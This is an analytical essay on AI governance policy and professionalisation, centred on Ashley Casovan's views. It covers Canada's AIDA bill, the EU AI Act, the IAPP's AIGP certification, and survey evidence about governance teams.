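The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), introduced in 2022, was a federal bill to regulate AI in the private sector. Casovan wrote about it with Carole Piovesan and Michael Pascu in the Canadian chapter of IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024). Under amendments proposed in late 2023, AIDA would have covered "high-impact" uses such as hiring, health care and policing. Before releasing a high-impact system, a company would have had to assess its possible harms, take measures against them, test whether those measures worked, and keep records. For general-purpose systems, which people can adapt to many uses, the company would also have had to confirm that a third party had assessed compliance. Later regulations and standards were to supply most of the detail.

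In April 2023 Casovan signed an open letter urging Parliament to pass AIDA. According to IT World Canada's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast*, the letter called the bill "directionally sound" and praised its reliance on regulations and standards that could adapt as AI changed. Geist (2023) criticized that reliance in *Why the Government Should Hit the Regenerate Button on Its AI Bill*. He argued that the bill said so little that nearly all the work would be left to regulations that would take years to write, and that the government had never held a full public consultation.

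Casovan defended the bill before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 7 December 2023, two months after joining the IAPP (*Evidence Number 102*, 2023). Casovan described the IAPP as "policy-neutral", except that it advocates for making AI governance a profession. Casovan offered to answer questions about AIDA in a personal capacity, and reaffirmed support for the letter as a board member of the Institute. But Casovan spoke for the IAPP in proposing that AIDA recognise a designated AI officer, and the IAPP trains and certifies people for such work.

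Casovan's other answers were mostly about how to check compliance:

- **Audits before release.** High-risk systems should have to meet a standard before they go on the market, with a mark like those for fair trade goods or green buildings.
- **Routine audits.** The amendments let a commissioner require an audit when a problem came to light. Casovan wanted regular outside audits, as in financial reporting, with software to make them faster.
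- **Requirements matched to harms.** A table could set out the likely harms in each setting, such as hiring or health care, and the safeguards for each. Casovan pointed to the Directive's impact levels as a model.
- **Notice and recourse.** People should know when a company is using AI on them, and be able to challenge the result.
- **Government use.** AIDA did not cover the federal government. Casovan thought that the rules for public bodies should have the force of an act, and that departments should buy AI on the same terms as AIDA set for companies.

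Casovan also admitted a weakness in the Directive. Departments had looked for an accepted standard to meet, but "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", which helps to explain the later work on certification. Casovan told the committee that companies should not write and mark their own tests, which is a fair objection to self-regulation. The objection also applies to the Directive's self-assessments and, in a different way, to the Institute's part in the ATB trial.

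Two other witnesses wanted to stop the bill. Bianca Wylie, who works on public interest technology, argued that harm always depends on where and how people use a system, so the government should begin with the ministries that already oversee banking, health or transport. Ana Brandusescu of McGill University wanted a new draft from outside the industry department, which was both promoting AI and planning to regulate it. Casovan agreed that Canada needed sector rules and more government consultation, but thought that sector rules alone would leave gaps, that some systems would fall under several regulators at once, and that there should be one point of accountability. Asked about the pace, Casovan said Canada was moving "way too slowly".

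Much of this disagreement is about how useful a law without details would be. Passing AIDA in 2023 would have created a commissioner and a duty to write rules, but companies would probably have waited years for specific requirements. Casovan was right that a fixed list of harms would soon be out of date. Casovan also suggested that standards committees could provide the public participation critics wanted, which is harder to accept. Four months later, the working group Casovan contributed to called the standards system the wrong place to decide the aims of responsible AI.

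### What followed AIDA in Canada

The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Tracker, a website that follows AI policy. A voluntary code for generative AI, launched in 2023 as a stopgap, remained in place, and 51 organisations had signed it by March 2025. Canada still has no general AI law. Bill C-36, the privacy bill that followed in June 2026, does not cover AI as a subject but includes duties for some automated decision systems, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026).

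Certification has returned as part of a national strategy. The prime minister launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, according to Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Torys' *AI for All* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a commitment to fund new standards and create certification programmes that help people identify trustworthy AI products. GTA Strategies' *Announcing Canada's National AI Strategy* calls the certification Canada Trusted AI Certification. If the certificate is to apply to products, ISO/IEC 42001 will not be enough on its own, and the government will face the same questions the Institute faced about pass marks, evidence and who pays the auditor.

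In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, an opinion column of 2 December 2026, Casovan commented on a different part of the strategy, welcoming its emphasis on human involvement in AI and hoping that such ideas would move "beyond rhetoric" in 2027. The column carries a note that the IAPP is policy neutral and publishes a range of opinions.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union did pass a general AI law, in 2024, and it relies heavily on conformity assessment. A company must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the company does this assessment itself. Outside bodies take part in some assessments, such as those of certain biometric systems and medical devices. If the company follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised under the Act, regulators presume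 that it meets the requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself create this presumption.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since extended the deadlines (Bartoletti, 2026, *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance*). In the December column, Casovan wrote that the approaching deadline was already shaping how European and multinational companies design and manage AI. Casovan had just returned from an IAPP conference in Brussels, where speakers discussed how to apply EN 18286, a new European standard for quality management systems, in much more detail than the year before. People at the conference are more likely than most to be preparing for the rules, so this is better evidence about specialists than about companies in general.

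Casovan also reported growing interest in AI assurance, a broad term for audits, tests and other ways to check claims about AI. Participants on Casovan's panel in Brussels worried that fear of catastrophic risk could overshadow problems with systems already in use. Casovan thought the two concerns lead to some of the same measures, including independent audits. For most high-risk systems, the Act lets the company that makes the system do the assessment instead of requiring an independent audit.

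## Making AI governance a profession, 2023 to 2026

The IAPP started in 2000 as the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a non-profit that trains and certifies people who look after personal data for companies and governments. It had just opened its AI Governance Center when it hired Casovan on 12 October 2023. The IAPP (2023) announced that Casovan would represent it publicly on AI governance, guide what the center produced, and deal with companies, regulators and international bodies. Casovan still held the job in December 2026.

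The IAPP, a privacy association, took up AI partly because employers were already giving the work to its members. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on an additional responsibility, though not always for AI. About a year after hiring Casovan, the IAPP formally widened its mission to cover AI governance, digital responsibility and cybersecurity law, according to The Privacy Advisor Podcast's *What makes an AI governance professional* (2025). By then Casovan had helped shape the center's training, certificate and conferences, and a textbook was forthcoming.

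### The argument for a profession

In the autumn of 2023, Casovan told the IAPP that the number of trained people had to grow as fast as AI. For five or six years, only "a niche chorus of people" had asked for guardrails, and then ChatGPT made the subject familiar to everyone. While still at the Institute, Casovan had told MIT Sloan Management Review that most organisations lacked a strong programme for any type of AI, let alone generative AI. The notes to Enzai's *AI Governance Podcast*, on which Casovan later appeared, call this the "workforce gap".

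The work also spans several occupations. In a spring 2026 interview, AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Casovan said it includes turning principles into rules, setting up committees, following standards, testing systems for bias and security risks, and considering wider ethical effects. Few people can both test a model for bias and interpret a privacy statute. Casovan told MIT Sloan Management Review that some executives thought statistical tests or good data would settle everything. Others, she said, ran responsible AI programmes with no oversight of the technology their organisation was using, and wrote requirements so generic that the technical staff had more questions than the programme could answer.

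Casovan's preferred remedy at the time was a governance board of business, technical, policy and legal staff. Such a board is compatible with an AI governance profession, since someone has to prepare the board's decisions and understand what each specialist is saying. A small company may also have to find all these skills in one or two people.

The last part of the argument is that the IAPP has already done this for privacy professionals. Casovan called that work "an incredible formula" that could also help people from other fields. The IAPP has awarded more than 100,000 certifications, and more than 41,000 people hold at least one, according to its *Certification FAQs*. These numbers are evidence that the IAPP can create a qualification many people want, but not that organisations with certified staff protect personal data better.

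In the December 2026 column, Casovan added that the people who buy, use and govern AI systems shape the future of AI, along with developers at the leading labs. If that is right, ordinary companies need trained people, just as the labs do. But they could get them by teaching lawyers, engineers and auditors about AI within their own fields, without a separate profession. Casovan's account of current practice is consistent with this. Some companies add AI governance to a privacy job and others create a new role, while accountants and internal auditors are starting to review AI systems and need their own training.

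### The AIGP

The IAPP's main tool for building the profession is a certificate for individuals, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). About 200 people took the first exam in Washington in April 2024, according to Swift (2024) in *IAPP's new AI thought leader says human element needed for system governance*. *AIGP Certification*, a guide from the training company Training Camp, says that candidates need no degree or experience. The fees below come from the IAPP's *AIGP Exam*.

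| Feature | AIGP in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exam | 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 85 count |
| Time | 2 hours 45 minutes, plus a 15-minute break |
| Pass mark | 300 on a scale from 100 to 500 |
| Exam fee | $649 for IAPP members, $799 for others |
| Term | Two years |
| Renewal | 20 credits of continuing education, plus $250 for non-members |

Members pay no separate renewal fee, but membership costs $295 a year. The IAPP gives no figure for AIGP holders alone in its FAQs.

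The current syllabus took effect in February 2026. As set out in the study guide, IAPP's *Certified AI Governance Professional* (2026), it has four parts:

1. **Foundations.** What AI is, why it needs governance, and what policies an organisation should have from design to retirement.
2. **Laws and standards.** How privacy law and other existing laws apply to AI, and what AI laws and industry standards add.
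3. **Development.** How to oversee design, training data, testing, release and maintenance.
4. **Deployment and use.** How to decide whether to use a system, assess it, and supervise it afterwards.

The previous version of the syllabus took effect on 3 February 2025, according to DataGrail's *The Essential AIGP Certification Study Guide for Privacy Teams*, so the IAPP has updated it in two consecutive years. The AIGP now also counts towards the IAPP's Fellow of Information Privacy designation. An older IAPP page listed only privacy certificates as qualifying.

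Some versions of the exam are slightly harder than others, so the IAPP converts the number of correct answers to a common scale. A score of 300 therefore does not mean that 60% of the answers were correct. After a trial period and statistical analysis, a board of experts decides how many correct answers a candidate needs to pass. Only the total counts, so a privacy lawyer who is weak on AI development can make up the points on legal questions. The Institute's certificate for AI systems limited how far strength in one area could offset weakness in another.

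The study guide has three sample questions, which cover what makes a system explainable, the main purpose of an AI impact assessment, and which three of five measures a company should track once a model is in use. The options for the third include data drift and response times. Other exam questions use case studies, but there are no essays. The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study.

Passing the exam is reasonable evidence that someone knows the vocabulary, the main laws and the usual steps. In its guide, the IAPP describes the certificate as proof of "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", which is about right. It also says the certificate demonstrates the ability to deploy AI in a way that "ensures safety and trust", which is too strong, because no candidate has to write an impact assessment, check a vendor's test results or persuade a sales director to delay a launch. A new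 graduate and someone with ten years in the job can earn the same certificate.

Employers may still value the AIGP. Heather Domin, who runs responsible AI at the technology company HCLTech, said it helps applicants stand out. Domin holds the certification and was speaking in an IAPP publication, so she is not a neutral source, and hiring preferences are weak evidence of who does the job well. A comparison of certified and uncertified staff, for example on how many risky systems each group caught before launch, would be much better evidence, but none of the IAPP material discussed here includes one.

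### What the surveys found

The IAPP's most detailed survey of the field is its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which it published with Credo AI, a seller of AI governance software. Casovan contributed to the report. The IAPP surveyed 671 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024 and collected case studies from seven companies. About 65% of respondents worked for organisations headquartered in North America.

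Of the organisations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance and 39% had a committee that dealt with it. Within a year, 98% of respondents expected to need more people for the work, but only 8% of organisations were recruiting AI governance professionals. Existing staff were probably taking on most of the new work, which supports the case for training more clearly than the case for a new occupation.

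The shortage of skills is harder to measure. The IAPP says in its summary that 23.5% of respondents had trouble finding qualified AI professionals, but a chart in the same publication gives the figure as 31%. Larger shares said their organisation did not understand the technology (49%) or its compliance duties (49%). The need for knowledge was therefore widespread, but only 13% complained about a lack of professional training or certification.

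AdExchanger reported in 2026 that 48% of companies lacked the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals, and that 67% gave the privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance. These figures are hard to assess because the article attributes them to recent IAPP research without giving a date or sample. They appear in the article's introduction, and Casovan does not repeat them in her quoted answers.

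The 67% in AdExchanger is probably a misreading. In the 2024 survey, 22% of respondents said that privacy had primary responsibility, the same share as for legal and compliance, while 17% named IT. Among respondents in organisations where privacy was in charge, 67% felt confident about complying with the EU's AI Act. The label beside that figure in a one-page IAPP summary reads "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function", which is close to AdExchanger's wording. AdExchanger's figure could come from a newer survey, but a rise from 22% to 67% in about two years would be surprising.

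The 48% figure is more plausible. In 2024, 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient. The two questions differ, so the lower figure does not show that budgets improved. *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026) drew on a survey of nearly 600 digital governance professionals and again found insufficient budgets among the main risks. It also reported that organisations were giving governance and compliance lower priority, probably in part because they feared falling behind.

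Casovan told AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", but the bias may be larger than that. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025), in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, describe a 74-question survey of IAPP members that ran from April to June 2025 and drew just over 600 responses. LaLonde (2026) published an open invitation to take part in the 2026 edition in *Digital governance in 2026*. People who join a governance association and volunteer for a long survey about governance are more likely than most to work somewhere that takes it seriously. The surveys therefore probably overstate how many organisations are working on AI governance, and how much of that work privacy teams do.

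The finding about resources has some outside support. ISACA, another professional association, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Teams Face Staffing Shortages and Budget Constraints, ISACA Warns*. In the same survey, 43% said their privacy budget was too small. ISACA also surveyed its own community, so its sample has a similar bias, and the survey covers privacy work in general. Still, if the teams that inherit AI governance are shrinking, a certificate will not give them more time to do the work.

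The IAPP's advice on who should lead AI governance has a weaker basis. It concluded that privacy or ethics and compliance teams are likely the better choice because respondents felt more confident about the AI Act where those teams were in charge (67% and 74%) than where IT was (36%). But that confidence doesn't establish compliance, since a team may feel confident because it knows the law well or because it is overlooking technical problems that IT can see. The respondents were also mostly judging arrangements from the privacy side.

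### Casovan's account of good practice

AdExchanger asked Casovan what good AI governance looks like today. The answer had six parts, and an invented case shows what each involves. A furniture shop uses ordinary software to track customer complaints. An update from the supplier then adds an AI agent that can answer customers, approve or refuse refunds, and close complaints.

1. *Find out where the organisation uses AI.* Casovan gave almost this example, an update after which a company suddenly has "an agentic AI chatbot". The shop's records still list the product as a complaints database, so somebody has to read the update notes and notice. The AI governance lead switches the agent off until the shop has reviewed it.
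2. *Define what good looks like, in policies, standards and principles.* The shop decides that the agent may answer questions about deliveries and approve small refunds. It may not refuse a refund or handle a complaint about an injury.
3. *Give someone real responsibility for decisions and oversight.* The head of customer service becomes the agent's owner. A small group from legal, security and privacy must approve any new powers, and the governance lead can turn the agent off without asking anyone.
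4. *Assess how this use affects people.* Casovan warned against looking only at the risk categories on a checklist, where a shop's chatbot might count as low risk. The review finds that the agent misreads complaints in poor English and closes them early, so some customers with broken furniture would never reach a person.
5. *Add technical and data safeguards that match those effects.* The shop tests the agent on old complaints, including badly written ones. It blocks access to payment details, keeps a log of every action, and sends uncertain cases to staff.
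6. *Meet the legal duties wherever the organisation operates.* The shop checks whether it must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, and how they can challenge a result.

A trained person can add most at the fourth step, because even a system with a good purpose may raise difficult questions. Casovan recalled that the Canadian government had wanted to contact Indigenous people about benefits they were entitled to. Given the history, this raised sensitive questions about what data to collect and how to sort people into groups.

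The order's one weakness is that legal duties come last. A shop that learned at step six that it could not use customer records in this way would have wasted most of its work. Casovan's own Directive has a better rule, which requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage. In practice, a competent team would check the law early and again at the end.

The first step depends heavily on suppliers. While at the Institute, Casovan told MIT Sloan Management Review that there was still no industry standard for adopting outside AI tools, and advised companies to settle risk, liability, documentation and monitoring with the developer in advance. The furniture shop could require its supplier to announce any new AI feature and leave it off by default. For the remaining steps, Houlihan's *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, published by the IAPP in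 November 2026, suggests checking that each use of AI has a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support its approval. The shop's agent would have had none of these on the morning of the update.

### Objections to the IAPP's approach

The IAPP has a financial interest in its advice. It publishes research showing a need for AI governance staff, campaigns for recognition of the profession, and sells the training, exam and membership that new entrants are likely to buy. Even Training Camp, which has its own reasons to promote the certificate, warns readers that a pay figure from an IAPP survey is "a signal rather than a promise".

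The IAPP's partial reply is that ANAB, the American accreditation body, recognises its certifications, and that the rules require it to keep certification separate from training. Its instructors cannot see the exam questions. Candidates do not have to buy a course, and can use a free syllabus and glossary. This makes it harder for the IAPP to sell people the answers. It does not settle whether employers need the certificate, since both departments belong to an organisation that benefits if employers think they do.

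It is also unclear whether the accreditation covers the AIGP. An IAPP page archived in November 2025 lists four accredited credentials, all for privacy. The IAPP may voluntarily apply the same separation to the AIGP, or may have gained accreditation for it since, but employers should ask.

Another objection is that the field is too young for a fixed syllabus. The IAPP found no clear best practice for organising an AI governance team, and Casovan told AdExchanger that "there isn't a consistent model yet". In September 2025, about 17 months after the first exam, Casovan was still drafting a framework of the skills that AI governance jobs require, according to The Privacy Advisor Podcast. Defining the job before writing the test would have been more natural. The IAPP may have studied the work in another way before 2024, but the sequence suggests that it put a high value on moving early.

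Yearly syllabus updates and required continuing education partly address this. Waiting would also have had a drawback, because companies were already assigning the work to people with no preparation. But someone who passed in 2024 can renew by collecting credits, without taking the newer exam, so two people with the same certification may have learned rather different things.

The most serious problem is a lack of authority. In the 2024 survey, 44% of respondents said that the lack of a clear mandate made it harder to report on AI governance, and 35% said that the function had too little representation at senior levels. On the podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*, Ravit Dotan argued that companies often know what they should do, but put AI ethics in separate teams without power or resources, and give engineers reasons to keep quiet. Trey Causey, another guest, pointed out that people see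 such a team's failures but not the harm it prevents. He thought that these teams need enough technical skill to build solutions themselves, which is far more than a multiple-choice exam can test.

Casovan's answer is the third step, a governance body with real responsibility. The survey slightly supports this. Among respondents who complained of an unclear mandate, 41% had an AI governance committee, while for most of the other difficulties, about half of the respondents who reported them had one. A committee may help to clarify who decides, or companies that have already clarified it may be more likely to set one up. Either way, senior management has to grant the power. However well the furniture shop's governance lead had done in the exam, the agent might have gone on closing complaints for weeks if the lead had needed the sales director's permission to switch it off.
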